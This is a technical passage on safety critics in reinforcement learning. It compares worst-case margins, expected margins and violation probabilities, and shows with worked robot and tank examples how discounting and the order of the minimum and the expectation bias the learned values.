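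The 2023 method learns a discounted version of the violation probability, using the discount factor to ensure convergence. This version equals E[γ^τ], which is at or below the true violation probability. The method weights the goal of reducing violations by this estimate and the goal of earning reward under a safety constraint by one minus the estimate, so an estimate that is too low gives reward too much weight.

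The meaning of the estimate also depends on which policy's failures it predicts. Ganai and colleagues want the violation probability of the safest policy, not of the one currently in training, so they update the estimate more slowly than the policy. When they update it faster, it tracks the current policy instead and reward performance suffers. The slow estimate suits their purpose, but it could be far too low to use as a warning about the policy that is actually running.

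The 2023 paper and the survey use different criteria for safety. The 2023 paper defines the safest policy as the one with the lowest expected discounted sum of costs, where a cost reflects the size of a violation. The survey defines the optimal function through the lowest violation probability. If a robot can choose only between the deep chain and the certain violation, the certain violation is safest under the first definition because its expected cost is lower, even though its violation probability is 1. Under the second, the deep chain is safest, with a violation probability of 0.01.

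### Removing the discount

Discounting makes E[γ^τ] differ from q. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, avoid discounting for deterministic systems. They argue that it makes critics less accurate and forces designers to add conservative thresholds. Their function labels a state-action pair 1 (unsafe) if the state is a failure or if every action available at the next state is labeled 1, and 0 otherwise.

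Without discounting, this equation too has more than one solution, and one of them always labels every state unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that for every other solution, some controller can keep the system within the states labelled safe forever without failing, and no trajectory can enter those states from outside. Such a solution may still label some safe states unsafe. For example, if two safe rooms have no door between them, one solution labels only the first room safe. To keep the network from labelling everything unsafe, the training algorithm uses examples that the designer already knows to be safe, and relabels the other data until the network's predictions agree with the equation.

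These binary labels record whether failure is possible, not how likely it is. Under a stochastic policy, the label is 1 if there is any chance of failure, so a 1% risk and certain failure get the same label. The paper contrasts its critic with risk-based critics, which average a discounted sum of failure signals. If an episode ends at its first failure, at time τ, that sum is γ^τ and the risk-based critic learns E[γ^τ].

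In a random system, the undiscounted equation for q has extra solutions for a similar reason. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) shows that adding any multiple of the safety probability to q gives another solution. Adding the safety probability itself gives 1 everywhere, so "failure is certain" solves the equation for every system, including one that never fails. For example, the gripping robot stays in the same state forever, so the equation only requires its value to equal itself, which any value does.

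Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, remove the extra solutions in two steps to find the probability of reaching a target. They warn that the discounted version of this probability can be far from the true one at practical values of γ, so they use it only to find the states where it is zero, from which the system can never reach the target. They fix the value at zero in those states, and the undiscounted equation then has only one solution on the remaining states, the true probability.

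For a fixed policy, an engineer could obtain q by replacing the target with the failure set. The proof assumes finitely many states and repeated visits to all the states still being estimated. It also requires the cut-off for "zero" to be below the smallest positive discounted probability. This last condition matters more for failures than for goals. A state with a 1% chance of failing after exactly 500 steps has a discounted failure probability of 0.000066 when γ = 0.99. With a cut-off of 0.001, the method would set its risk to zero.

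### Certificates for reaching a goal

Discounting is less dangerous when the event is a success. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting anyone on the way. The reach-avoid probability is the chance that it does so under a given policy. They define a reach-avoid probability certificate as a function that never exceeds this probability.

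Their construction uses a positive constant K and two functions, with negative numbers now meaning success. The first function, h, is K in unsafe states and -K everywhere else. The second, ℓ, is -K in the target and may take any positive value outside it, so only h is strictly two-valued. The critic solves

V(x) = max{h(x), min{ℓ(x), γE[V(x')]}}

This update is a contraction for the same reason as the discounted safety Bellman equation. The theorem is that if V(x) is negative, the reach-avoid probability from x is at least -V(x)/K.

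The proof starts from the value V, which is -K in the target, K in unsafe states, and min{ℓ(x), γE[V(x')]} everywhere else. Since ℓ is positive in these remaining states, a negative V(x) there must equal γE[V(x')].

Let u(x) be -V(x)/K where V is negative, and 0 elsewhere. Then u is 1 in the target, 0 in unsafe states, and satisfies u(x) ≤ γE[u(x')] in all other states. Apply this inequality repeatedly until the run enters the target or an unsafe state. Runs that enter the target safely at time T contribute γ^T, and runs that enter an unsafe state first contribute nothing. Runs still undecided after n steps contribute at most γ^n, which vanishes as n grows. So

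u(x) ≤ E[γ^T; success] ≤ P(success)

where the middle term is the average of γ^T, with unsuccessful runs counted as zero. Pan and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that -V/K satisfies a condition from Xue's work. In training, their update takes the maximum and minimum for each sampled next state, not for the average. The argument above covers that version too, because min{ℓ(x), γV(x')} is negative only if V(x') is, and it then equals γV(x').

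Suppose a vehicle drives for nine steps. On the tenth, it docks with probability 0.9; otherwise it skids and then hits a shelf. With γ = 0.99, the discount for ten steps is 0.904. If ℓ is 0.01K in the skid state, the value there is 0.01K, and the certified probability at the start is 0.904 × (0.9 - 0.001) = 0.813. If ℓ is K in the skid state, the value there is 0.99K, and the certified probability falls to 0.904 × (0.9 - 0.099) = 0.724. Both are valid lower bounds on the true safety probability of 0.9, but the second is looser only because the designer chose a larger ℓ for the skid state, where a collision is already certain.

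Over long distances the discount dominates. A vehicle that is certain to dock after 500 steps gets a certificate below 1%. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues divide by a compensation factor φ, the average of γ^T over successful runs only:

estimated probability = -V/(Kφ)

If V and φ are exact, this estimate is a certified lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. The middle term of the proof, E[γ^T; success], equals φ times that probability, so u/φ can't exceed it. For the vehicle with the smaller ℓ, the result is 0.899. The paper says that the estimate is not a certified bound, which is true in practice because neural networks estimate both V and φ. If the estimate of φ is 10% too low, u/φ is 11% too high.

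So discounting lowers the probability of whichever event the critic tracks. If that event is a failure, the critic is too optimistic, and if it is a success, too pessimistic. An engineer who can identify a region from which failure is impossible can use both errors to bracket the safety probability:

E[γ^T; success] ≤ p ≤ 1 - E[γ^τ]

Here success means entering that region without failing first. For the battery, the region is the permanent state one degree below the limit. With γ = 0.99, the lower bound on the probability of success is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and the upper bound is 1 - 0.0099 = 0.9901. The true probability is 0.99. Finding the region is difficult, and no such region exists for a robot with a 1% risk of failure at every step.

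### The price of binary signals

Unlike a margin in metres, which changes whenever the robot moves, a binary margin is the same one metre from the wall as one centimetre from it. Pan and colleagues describe how this makes learning difficult with an equation that sets the value to 1 at the target, 0 in unsafe states, and γ times the average next value in every other state. The learner gets no informative feedback until a run reaches the target, and an agent also trained to save energy may learn to stay near its starting point.

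In theory, this binary equation has the better certificate, because its solution is exactly E[γ^T; success], the upper limit for the certificate from the shaped equation with ℓ. Dividing the solution by the compensation factor φ gives the exact reach-avoid probability. On FrozenLake, a small grid world, Pan and colleagues compare estimates from the binary equation with the true probability and find that the compensation factor makes the estimates much less conservative. The same division would turn E[γ^τ] into q, but φ would then have to come from failed runs, which are rare in a reasonably safe system.

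The shaped equation, however, trained better policies. With the same number of iterations and the compensation factor in both methods, policies trained with the binary equation reached the target in 32% of runs on Safety Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with noisy actions, and those trained with the shaped equation reached it in 94%. On the three other tasks, the binary equation achieved between 44% and 47%, and the shaped one between 78% and 88%. These results matter because a tight certificate is of little use if the policy it describes usually misses the target. But they measure how well the policies perform, not how accurately the critics estimate probabilities, and the binary method might catch up with more training.

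The required probability in these experiments was also a chosen setting rather than a forecast. Pan and colleagues set it to 0.5 by default, and on Safety Hopper any setting from 0.1 to 0.7 produced high reach rates. Settings of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little gain.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to train two critics. Ganai and colleagues learn safe behaviour from a cost critic that responds to the size and frequency of violations, and use the binary function only for the probability. A robot could likewise choose its actions using a graded margin while a second, binary critic estimates its risk. The second critic must evaluate the policy that is running, so it must be trained at least as fast as that policy changes.

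## When does the worst-case margin disagree with the other two?

The worst-case margin W can disagree with both the expected margin and the safety probability when every available action might end in failure. Suppose a robot in a state with margin 1 has three actions, each leading in one step to a state where it stays for good:

| Action | Lowest margin M | E[M] | p | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or -0.1, with equal chance | 0.45 | 0.5 | -0.1 |
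| B | +0.1 with probability 0.99, -5 with probability 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.99 | -5 |
| C | -0.05 for certain | -0.05 | 0 | -0.05 |

A robot that maximises the expected margin picks A and fails half the time. If it maximises the safety probability, it picks B and fails once in a hundred runs. Although the worst-case margin is the most cautious of the three criteria, a robot that maximises it picks C and fails every time.

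### Why the cautious criterion picks certain failure

W depends only on the depth of the worst violation, not on its probability. If B's bad outcome happened once in a million runs, B's W would still be -5 and the robot would still choose C, because C's violation is the shallowest.

Choosing the action with the highest W can't lead the robot to a riskier action if at least one action is safe against every disturbance (W ≥ 0). The chosen action then also has W ≥ 0, so its safety probability is 1, which no other action can beat. For example, if we add an action D with a margin of 0.01 under every disturbance, the highest W becomes 0.01. The robot then picks D and never fails, though A still has the highest expected margin.

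Unfortunately, that is also when a safety filter intervenes most. The usual filter replaces an action of negative value with the action of highest value. If the values are worst-case margins and the robot proposes B, the filter substitutes C and raises the chance of failure from 1% to 100%. Neither discounting nor an increasing rescaling of the margin would help, since both leave the order of the three actions unchanged. An engineer could instead have the filter take an action with W ≥ 0 if there is one, and otherwise maximise p. This two-stage rule picks D when D is available and B when it isn't.

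Whether C is a mistake depends on what a violation costs. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit to cover the costs that the robot may cause. If the cost equals the depth of the violation, the average cost is 0.5 × 0.1 for A, 0.01 × 5 for B and 0.05 for C. A risk-neutral agency asks for this average, which is 0.05 in all three cases, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. An agency that wants the deposit to cover every possible cost asks for 0.1, 5 and 0.05, so C requires the smallest deposit.

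C is a reasonable choice if a violation of 0.05 is tolerable and one of 5 is ruinous. However, tolerating 0.05 means that the boundary is in the wrong place. Moving it by 0.05 gives C a worst-case margin of 0 and a safety probability of 1, so the two criteria agree on C. If 0.05 is not tolerable, choosing C means accepting certain failure to avoid a 1% risk of a larger violation.

The choice of B also has a weakness, since p would be the same if the bad outcome were -5 million. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with a rule based only on the smallest cost that a robot exceeds with probability at most 30%, which is closely related to a chance constraint. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. The second controller ranks higher under this rule because 1.99 is less than 2. Majumdar and Pavone accept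 chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where the size of the cost matters.

They also propose six axioms for a sensible measure of risk, but these don't settle the choice between A and C, because expected cost and worst-case cost both satisfy all six. For practical use, they favour measures between the two, such as conditional value-at-risk.

### What always holds

Some inferences between the three quantities are safe. Assume that W covers every disturbance that can actually occur, and that the policy is the same throughout. Every run then has M ≥ W, and an average of numbers that are all at least W is itself at least W:

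W ≤ E[M]

If W ≥ 0, no run can fail, so p = 1, and the inequality gives E[M] ≥ 0. A negative expected margin therefore implies a negative worst-case margin. It also implies q > 0, by the earlier bound q ≥ -E[M]/b.

The three actions refute most of the converses:

| Invalid inference | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| E[M] ≥ 0, so W ≥ 0 | A has E[M] = 0.45 and W = -0.1 |
| E[M] ≥ 0, so p = 1 | A has E[M] = 0.45 and p = 0.5 |
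| W < 0, so E[M] < 0 | B has W = -5 and E[M] = 0.049 |
| q > 0, so E[M] < 0 | B has q = 0.01 and E[M] = 0.049 |
| Higher W, so higher p | C has a higher W than B, but p is 0 instead of 0.99 |

The remaining converse, that p = 1 implies W ≥ 0, depends on which disturbances W allows. It holds if every allowed sequence of disturbances, up to any finite step, has positive probability. If W is below zero, then some allowed sequence leads to failure at some finite step. The disturbances up to that step have positive probability, so q is positive and p is below 1.

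If the worst-case calculation includes sequences of events that can't happen, W can be negative even when p = 1. Suppose a robot starts with a margin of 0.5 and drives for two steps in gusty weather. A gust pushes it 0.4 towards the wall, and a lull leaves it where it is. Gusts and lulls are equally likely at the first step and after a lull, but a gust is always followed by a lull. The lowest possible margin is then 0.1, so p = 1. A worst-case calculation that allows a gust or a lull at every step includes the impossible sequence of two gusts, and gives W = 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3.

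p and W can also disagree when the disturbance is continuous, because each exact value has probability zero. If wind speed is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a latch fails only at exactly 1, then p = 1 but W is negative. Ignoring outcomes of probability zero avoids this. Chapman and colleagues do so in their 2019 paper by defining the worst case as the limit of conditional value-at-risk. With that definition, p = 1 exactly when W ≥ 0.

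### Choosing the disturbance set

Gaussian noise has no largest value. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the next state is the action plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the state must stay between -1 and 1. Even with the best action, which is always 0, each step has about a 32% chance of failure, so the chance of surviving ten steps is about 2%.

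If the noise is ten times smaller, failure requires a deviation of ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³ per step. But if the disturbance set is the whole number line, W is -b, the lowest value the margin can take, for both systems and every policy, so W can't distinguish a very unsafe system from a very safe one. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore does not guarantee safety for general unbounded noise and instead limits the probability of leaving the safe set within N steps.

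The limit on N isn't always necessary. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out that a chance constraint can hold forever under unbounded noise, provided that the probability of a first violation at step t falls fast enough as t grows. It gives additive noise with a shrinking variance as one case. Suppose the noise in the example above starts with a variance of 0.01, which then halves at every step. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of 1 or more by the variance, so with the action always at 0,

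q ≤ 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.02

The system has at least a 98% chance of never failing, although W is still -b.

An engineer can make W informative again by leaving out the most extreme disturbances. Let the disturbance set contain each step's disturbance with probability at least 1 - ε, independently of the other steps, and suppose that W over this set is at least zero for N steps. All N disturbances lie in the set with probability at least (1 - ε)^N, and whenever they do, M ≥ W ≥ 0. Therefore

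q ≤ 1 - (1 - ε)^N

If the disturbances aren't independent, the weaker bound q ≤ Nε still holds, because the chance that at least one disturbance falls outside the set is at most the sum of the separate chances.

For scalar Gaussian noise, a set reaching three standard deviations either side of the mean leaves out 0.27% of disturbances, which gives a bound on q of 0.93 over 1,000 steps. The bound falls to 0.061 at four standard deviations and 0.0006 at five. A critic can therefore have W ≥ 0 over a three-sigma set even if most 1,000-step runs end in failure.

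Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, use the bound in the opposite direction. They start from an allowed failure probability α over N steps, choose a set that contains each step's disturbance with probability (1 - α)^(1/N), and require the constraints to hold for every disturbance in the set. With α = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the set must extend about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean if the noise is Gaussian. For noise of unknown shape they suggest versions of Chebyshev's inequality, which in the scalar case require about 315 standard deviations for the same guarantee. Few systems could tolerate disturbances that large, so the method quickly loses its practical value when the tails are unknown.

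As Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli note, the result is conservative. A disturbance outside the set doesn't have to cause a failure, and large disturbances in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a margin starts at 30 and changes at each of 100 steps by an independent random amount, uniformly distributed between -1 and 1. In the worst case it falls by 1 at every step, so W = -70. To get W ≥ 0, the engineer would have to exclude every change larger than 0.3 in either direction. The probability that all 100 changes are that small is 0.3¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so the bound allows a failure probability of almost 1.

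Cosner and colleagues get much further by using the variance as well, through a result called Freedman's inequality. Suppose the margin doesn't fall on average, never drops more than δ below its expected value in one step, and has a variance of at most σ² per step. Their theorem then gives

q ≤ (v/(λ + v))^(λ + v) × e^λ

where λ is the starting margin divided by δ, and v is Nσ²/δ². In the example δ = 1 and σ² = 1/3, so λ = 30 and v = 33.3, and the bound on q is 0.000024. A system with a worst-case margin of -70 therefore fails in fewer than one run in 40,000.

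### A guarantee without probabilities

Robust control, the tradition behind W, leaves out probabilities, which makes sense when there is too little data to estimate a reliable distribution. Robust methods need only the range of possible disturbances, while stochastic methods usually need the whole distribution (Yang, 2017, *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*). A controller based on a wrong distribution may violate its safety constraints even though its calculated safety probability is high.

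Small errors in the estimated distribution can matter a great deal, because safety often depends on the rarest disturbances. The Gaussian set at four standard deviations has a bound of 0.061 over 1,000 steps. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than the estimate, the set reaches only 3.2 true standard deviations, and the bound rises to 0.75. A robust guarantee holds for any distribution of disturbances within the assumed range, but that range has to be known, and a single disturbance outside it voids the guarantee.

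Researchers in stochastic reachability object that the worst-case guarantee is often too restrictive. Majumdar and Pavone write that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". In simulations by Cosner and colleagues, a one-dimensional state shrinks by 1% per step and receives a random push of at most 1. The worst-case guarantee is only that the state stays above -100, where the 1% shrinkage cancels a full push downward. Their probability bound was much less conservative, though still above the failure rates in the simulations.

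In the 2021 paper, Chapman and colleagues set two conditions for using robust methods: probabilities are unavailable, and the resulting cautious policy is still useful in practice. The second condition explains much of the disagreement. If a useful policy achieves W ≥ 0, the objection about conservatism has little force, because p is already 1 and knowing the probabilities could not raise it. If no useful policy achieves W ≥ 0, a negative W shows only that failure is possible under the assumed disturbances, and that may be true of almost any moving machine. The engineer then needs at least rough probabilities to choose between A, B and C.

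### Random and adversarial inputs together

Some systems face both chance and either an opponent or an uncertainty that nobody can describe with probabilities. In *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025) give the example of a water tank whose monthly rainfall is random with a known distribution, while demand can be anything within a range. They treat demand as an adversary's choice and look for the highest failure probability the adversary can cause. The worst demand is always the highest if the danger is an empty tank, and always the lowest if the danger is an overflow.

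If running dry and overflowing both count as failures, the highest failure probability depends on whether the adversary sees the rain before choosing demand. Suppose a tank with a capacity of 3 units contains 1.5. Over the next month, rain adds 0 or 2 units with equal probability, and the adversary can remove between 0 and 2. An adversary who sees the rain first can remove 2 units in a dry month, which empties the tank, and nothing in a wet month, which makes it overflow, so the failure probability is 1. An adversary who must choose before the rain can cause only one of these failures, so the highest failure probability is 0.5. With a steady demand of 1 unit, the level ends at 0.5 or 2.5 and failure is impossible.

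In Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan's definition of the one-step failure probability, the adversary sees the random input before acting, so the probability would be 1 here. In *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019), the controller commits to a randomised policy, and the adversary observes it before responding. A reported worst-case failure probability is hard to interpret without knowing what the adversary sees before acting.

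Yang uses the same kind of game to deal with an unknown distribution. The adversary picks the distribution of each disturbance from an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that fit what the engineer knows, such as a mean and a variance. It sees the controller's current action, but not the disturbance that chance will then produce. The recursion for the safety probability needs only a small change:

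P(s) = 1[g(s) ≥ 0] × max min E[P(s')]

The first factor is 1 or 0, as in Schmid and Lygeros's method. The maximum is over actions, and the minimum is over the distributions in the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) extends this approach to tasks that also require reaching a target. Its ambiguity set contains all distributions within a chosen distance of an estimated one.

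As the ambiguity set grows, P changes from a probabilistic measure of safety to a worst-case one. Under a fixed policy, if the set contains only the true distribution, P equals p. If it contains every distribution on the disturbance set, including those that make one disturbance certain, the adversary can force any allowed sequence, so P is 1 if W ≥ 0 and 0 if W < 0.

This criterion ranks the three actions more sensibly than W does. Suppose the engineer knows only that A fails with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and B with a probability of at most 0.05. The lowest safety probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.95 for B and 0 for C, so the robot picks B. Because C scores 0, it can never beat the others, though all three would tie at 0 if the engineer knew nothing about how likely A and B are to fail.

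Letting an adversary lower the expected margin instead, as in Rao and colleagues' equation, doesn't have this effect. Without discounting, the lowest expected margin an adversary can cause lies between W and the ordinary expected margin, so it can still be positive when failure is likely. For example, if the adversary can't influence the outcome of action A, the expected margin stays at 0.45 even though the robot fails half the time.

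## What does a safety critic converge to when transitions are random?

Under a fixed policy, a safety critic converges to a value that is never below the expected margin and is often above it. The value can be positive when the expected margin is negative. The size of the gap depends partly on whether training averages over next states before or after taking the minimum with the present margin.

This didn't show up in the chains that start at g = 1, because 1 is their highest margin. The order can matter once a margin recovers after coming close to failure.

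### Two equations for one critic

The sampled-target critic takes the minimum for each next state and then averages:

V(s) = (1 - γ) g(s) + γ E[min{g(s), V(s')}]

The averaged-target critic averages the next values and then takes the minimum:

V(s) = (1 - γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), E[V(s')]}

Both updates are contractions with factor γ, so each equation has exactly one solution.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces the sampled-target critic. Each recorded transition gives a target, (1 - γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), V(s')}, and the squared-error fit averages these targets. The minimum is therefore taken for each transition before averaging.

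For the averaged-target critic, the learner needs E[V(s')] before it takes the minimum with g(s). It can compute this average from known transition probabilities, as in dynamic programming on a grid. With a simulator, it can restart from the same state many times and average V(s') over the sampled next states. It could also train a second network to predict V(s') by squared error, then take the minimum of that prediction and g(s).

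### The order of the values

For a fixed policy, starting from state s,

W ≤ E[M] ≤ E[D] ≤ sampled-target V ≤ averaged-target V ≤ g(s)

The first inequality holds because no run has a margin below W. The last holds because the minimum in the averaged-target equation is at most g(s), so the right side is at most (1 - γ) g(s) + γ g(s) = g(s).

The three in the middle rest on two facts. The first is monotonicity, which means that raising a guess never lowers the result of an update. If one update doesn't lower a guess in any state, later updates won't either, so they converge to a solution at least as high as the guess.

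The second fact is Jensen's inequality, applied to capping numbers at g(s). The average of the capped numbers is at most the capped average. For example, if the numbers are 1 and -0.5 and the cap is 0.2, capping first gives 0.2 and -0.5, which average to -0.15. Averaging first gives 0.25, which the cap reduces to 0.2. Capping first gives a lower result here because it reduces the high number before it can offset the low one.

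**E[M] ≤ E[D].** Along a single run, let M(t) be the lowest margin from time t on. Since min{g(s(t)), M(t+1)} = M(t), substituting M for D in the update gives (1 - γ) g(s(t)) + γ M(t). This is at least M(t), because the current margin is at least the lowest one. So D is at least M on every run, and therefore on average.

**E[D] ≤ sampled-target V.** Let d(s) be the average of D over all runs from s. Once the next state s' is fixed, D(t+1) has average d(s'), so by Jensen's inequality the average of min{g(s), D(t+1)} is at most min{g(s), d(s')}. Averaging over next states shows that d(s) is at most the sampled-target update applied to d. Because the update is monotone, d(s) is also at most the solution V(s).

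The sampled-target V is less than or equal to the averaged-target V because, by Jensen's inequality, applying the averaged-target update to the sampled-target solution never lowers it.

If margins never rise along any run, the cap never removes anything, so E[D] and the two critics coincide. They also coincide when margins take only two values. They can differ when g takes more than two values and can rise again.

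### A branch one step ahead

A robot is 0.7 metres from the wall, so g = 0.2. At the next step it either swings out to a permanent margin of 1 or skids into the wall and stays at -0.5, with equal probability. With γ = 0.99, the two critics are

sampled-target V = 0.002 + 0.99 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (-0.5)) = -0.1465

averaged-target V = 0.002 + 0.99 × min{0.2, 0.25} = 0.2

The lowest margin is 0.2 in a good run and -0.5 in a bad one, so E[M] = -0.15. The sampled-target critic's value is close to this. The averaged-target critic gives the same value as it would for a robot that stays at 0.2 forever and never fails.

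A learner that averages a few next values before taking the minimum converges to a value in between. The average of two independent samples is 1, 0.25 or -0.5, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. After capping at 0.2, the mean is 0.025, and the critic's value is +0.027. With ten samples, the critic's value is +0.127. Each extra sample makes the estimate of E[V(s')] more accurate but moves the critic's value further from the expected margin.

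### A branch two steps ahead

The sampled-target critic did well because the branch came immediately after the start. The next example inserts a state with g = 1 between the two. The robot passes 0.7 metres from the wall, moves out to 1.5 metres, and then reaches the wet patch, where it either grips and keeps its margin of 1 or skids into the wall.

At the wet patch, both equations give 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2575. At the start, both give

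V = 0.002 + 0.99 × min{0.2, 0.2575} = 0.2

The robot still hits the wall half the time, and E[M] is still -0.15. The discounted minimum margin D is 0.2 if the tyres grip and 0.002 + 0.99 × (-0.485) = -0.478 if they don't, so E[D] = -0.139.

| Quantity at the start | Branch one step ahead | Branch two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| W | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| E[M] | -0.15 | -0.15 |
| E[D] | -0.1465 | -0.139 |
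| Sampled-target V | -0.1465 | 0.2 |
| Averaged-target V | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Present margin g | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The error comes from the value at the wet patch, where a grip counts as 1 and offsets the skid's -0.5. A run that has already been at 0.2 can't have a minimum margin above 0.2, so the grip should count as only 0.2. But the state at the wet patch doesn't include the earlier margin, so the calculation can apply the 0.2 cap only at the start, when it has already averaged 1 and -0.5 and can no longer cap the grip separately.

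Letting γ approach 1 doesn't help, since V stays at 0.2 while E[D] falls to -0.15.

The critic can therefore choose badly even when judged by the expected margin. Suppose the robot can instead move from the start to a state with a permanent margin of 0.1. That action has value 0.002 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.101, so a robot that follows either critic heads for the wet patch. A robot that maximises the expected margin chooses the permanent margin of 0.1 and never fails.

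### How large the excess can be

We omit discounting here because it adds its own excess, and we assume each run lasts a fixed number of steps. Both equations then imply V(s) ≤ E[V(s')], so the critic's value never falls on average from one step to the next.

Pick any level m below the starting value V, and let P be the probability that the value drops to m or lower at some point in the run. Stop the run at that point, or at its end if the drop never comes. The average value on stopping is at least V. It is also at most mP + a(1 - P), because no value exceeds a. Therefore

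P ≤ (a - V)/(a - m)

A run's minimum margin is at least the lowest value that the critic takes along it, since V never exceeds g. Adding up the probabilities P over all levels from -b to V, with an integral, bounds the expected drop:

V - E[M] ≤ (a - V) ln((a + b)/(a - V))

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a value of 0.2 implies only that the expected margin is at least -0.30. The value must be at least about 0.54 to guarantee an expected margin of zero or more. For any V, the right side is at most (a + b)/e, or 37% of the margin's range.

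A random walk shows that this bound can't be improved much. At each step, the margin rises or falls by the same tiny amount with equal probability, until it reaches a or -b. On a long enough run, the averaged-target value is essentially the present margin, because the average next margin equals the present one. The expected minimum is lower than that value by almost exactly the right side of the bound.

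### The same problem with maximum rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem, with a maximum in place of a minimum, when they tried to maximise the highest reward in an episode instead of the total. *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) gives drug design as a motive, because a search that finds one excellent molecule has succeeded whatever the others were worth. In the paper's example, a grid of gold mines, ordinary Q-learning maximises the total reward and follows the bottom row, collecting 27.5. The paper's method follows the top row, which yields 26.8 in total but contains the richest mine, worth 9.

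Flipping the sign turns a maximum reward into a minimum margin and reverses the direction of the error. A safety critic's value is at least the expected minimum, so a maximum-reward critic's value is at most the expected maximum.

According to *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), Quah and Quek first attempted a learning rule for the maximum reward in 2006, but wrongly interchanged the expectation and the maximum. The paper also reports that Gottipati and colleagues corrected the mistake in 2020, but that their values still differ from the expected maximum if anything is random. Cui and Yu then proved in 2023 that replacing the sum in the standard update with a maximum works only in deterministic settings.

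The 2020 paper doesn't cite Quah and Quek, and it contains a version of the same mistake. Gottipati and colleagues define the value as an expected maximum, but their derivation moves the average over later rewards inside the maximum as if this left the value unchanged. Their learning rule takes the maximum for each sampled next state, like a sampled-target critic, but their convergence proof averages before taking the maximum, like an averaged-target critic. These versions all agree on the gold-mine grid because its moves are deterministic.

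Veviurko and colleagues give a three-state example in which the recursion ranks two policies in the wrong order. Both policies earn 6 for the first action. The first policy then earns 12 or 0, and the second earns 9 or 7, each with equal probability. The highest reward is therefore 12 or 6 under the first policy, which averages 9, and 9 or 7 under the second, which averages 8. But the recursion averages the second reward before comparing it with the 6, so it gives max{6, 6} = 6 for the first policy and max{6, 8} = 8 for the second.

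They add that the safety critics of Fisac and colleagues and of Hsu and colleagues also apply only to deterministic environments and policies. In a stochastic setting, the recursion doesn't generally return the expected maximum cost along a trajectory, although Ganai and colleagues say in their survey that it would. Suppose a robot has a cost of 0.2 now, 0 at the next step, and then 0 or 0.3 with equal chance. The expected maximum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, but the recursion gives max{0.2, 0.15} = 0.2.

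The survey assigns zero cost to every acceptable state, which limits the error because clearance can't offset a violation. The recursion even gives the correct average if the first violation in each run is also the worst. It gives the wrong average when a mild violation comes first and a deeper one may follow.

Random transitions can come from the policy alone. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (Ge and Fan, 2024) studies a deterministic system, but its training method needs a policy that chooses actions at random. The paper therefore defines the value during training as the solution of an undiscounted sampled-target equation. In its convention, a value of zero or below means that the robot has reached its goal. A value that is too high therefore makes the goal look harder to reach, whereas in a safety critic it makes failure look easier to avoid. After this phase,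 the method fine-tunes the value on a deterministic version of the policy. Because the dynamics are also deterministic, there are no longer any random outcomes to average over.

### Carrying the lowest margin along

The critic went wrong at the wet patch because its input didn't include the earlier margin of 0.2. For rewards, Veviurko and colleagues add the missing information by giving the value function a second input y, which stands for the best reward so far, an idea from stochastic optimal control. At each step, the update takes the larger of y and the new reward, divides it by γ to cancel the discount at the next step, and passes the result on as the new y. They prove that this update is a contraction and that its solution is the expected value of the larger of y and the best discounted reward still to come. Since rewards are never negative in their setting, setting y = 0 gives the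 expected maximum discounted reward.

For a safety critic, let y be the lowest margin so far, and let m = min{y, g(s)} be the lowest margin including the present one. One version of the repaired equation is

U(s, y) = (1 - γ) m + γ E[U(s', m)]

Here the minimum is taken over two margins that the robot has actually encountered. The minimum contains no average, so Jensen's inequality no longer creates a gap. This update is a contraction too.

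In the second example, we set y = 1, the highest possible margin, at the start. The running minimum becomes 0.2 there and is still 0.2 at the wet patch. It remains 0.2 if the tyres grip and drops to -0.5 otherwise. Without discounting, the value is the average of these two final numbers, -0.15, which equals E[M]. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.002 + 0.99 × (-0.15) = -0.1465 at the wet patch and 0.002 + 0.99 × (-0.1465) = -0.143 at the start.

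This is slightly below E[D], which was -0.139. If the episode stops at each step with probability 0.01, U is the average of the lowest margin up to the stop. A run that stops at the wet patch counts as 0.2 in U. D counts that stop at the full margin of 1, with weight 0.01, and only then compares the result with the start, so it contains a small amount of the same error.

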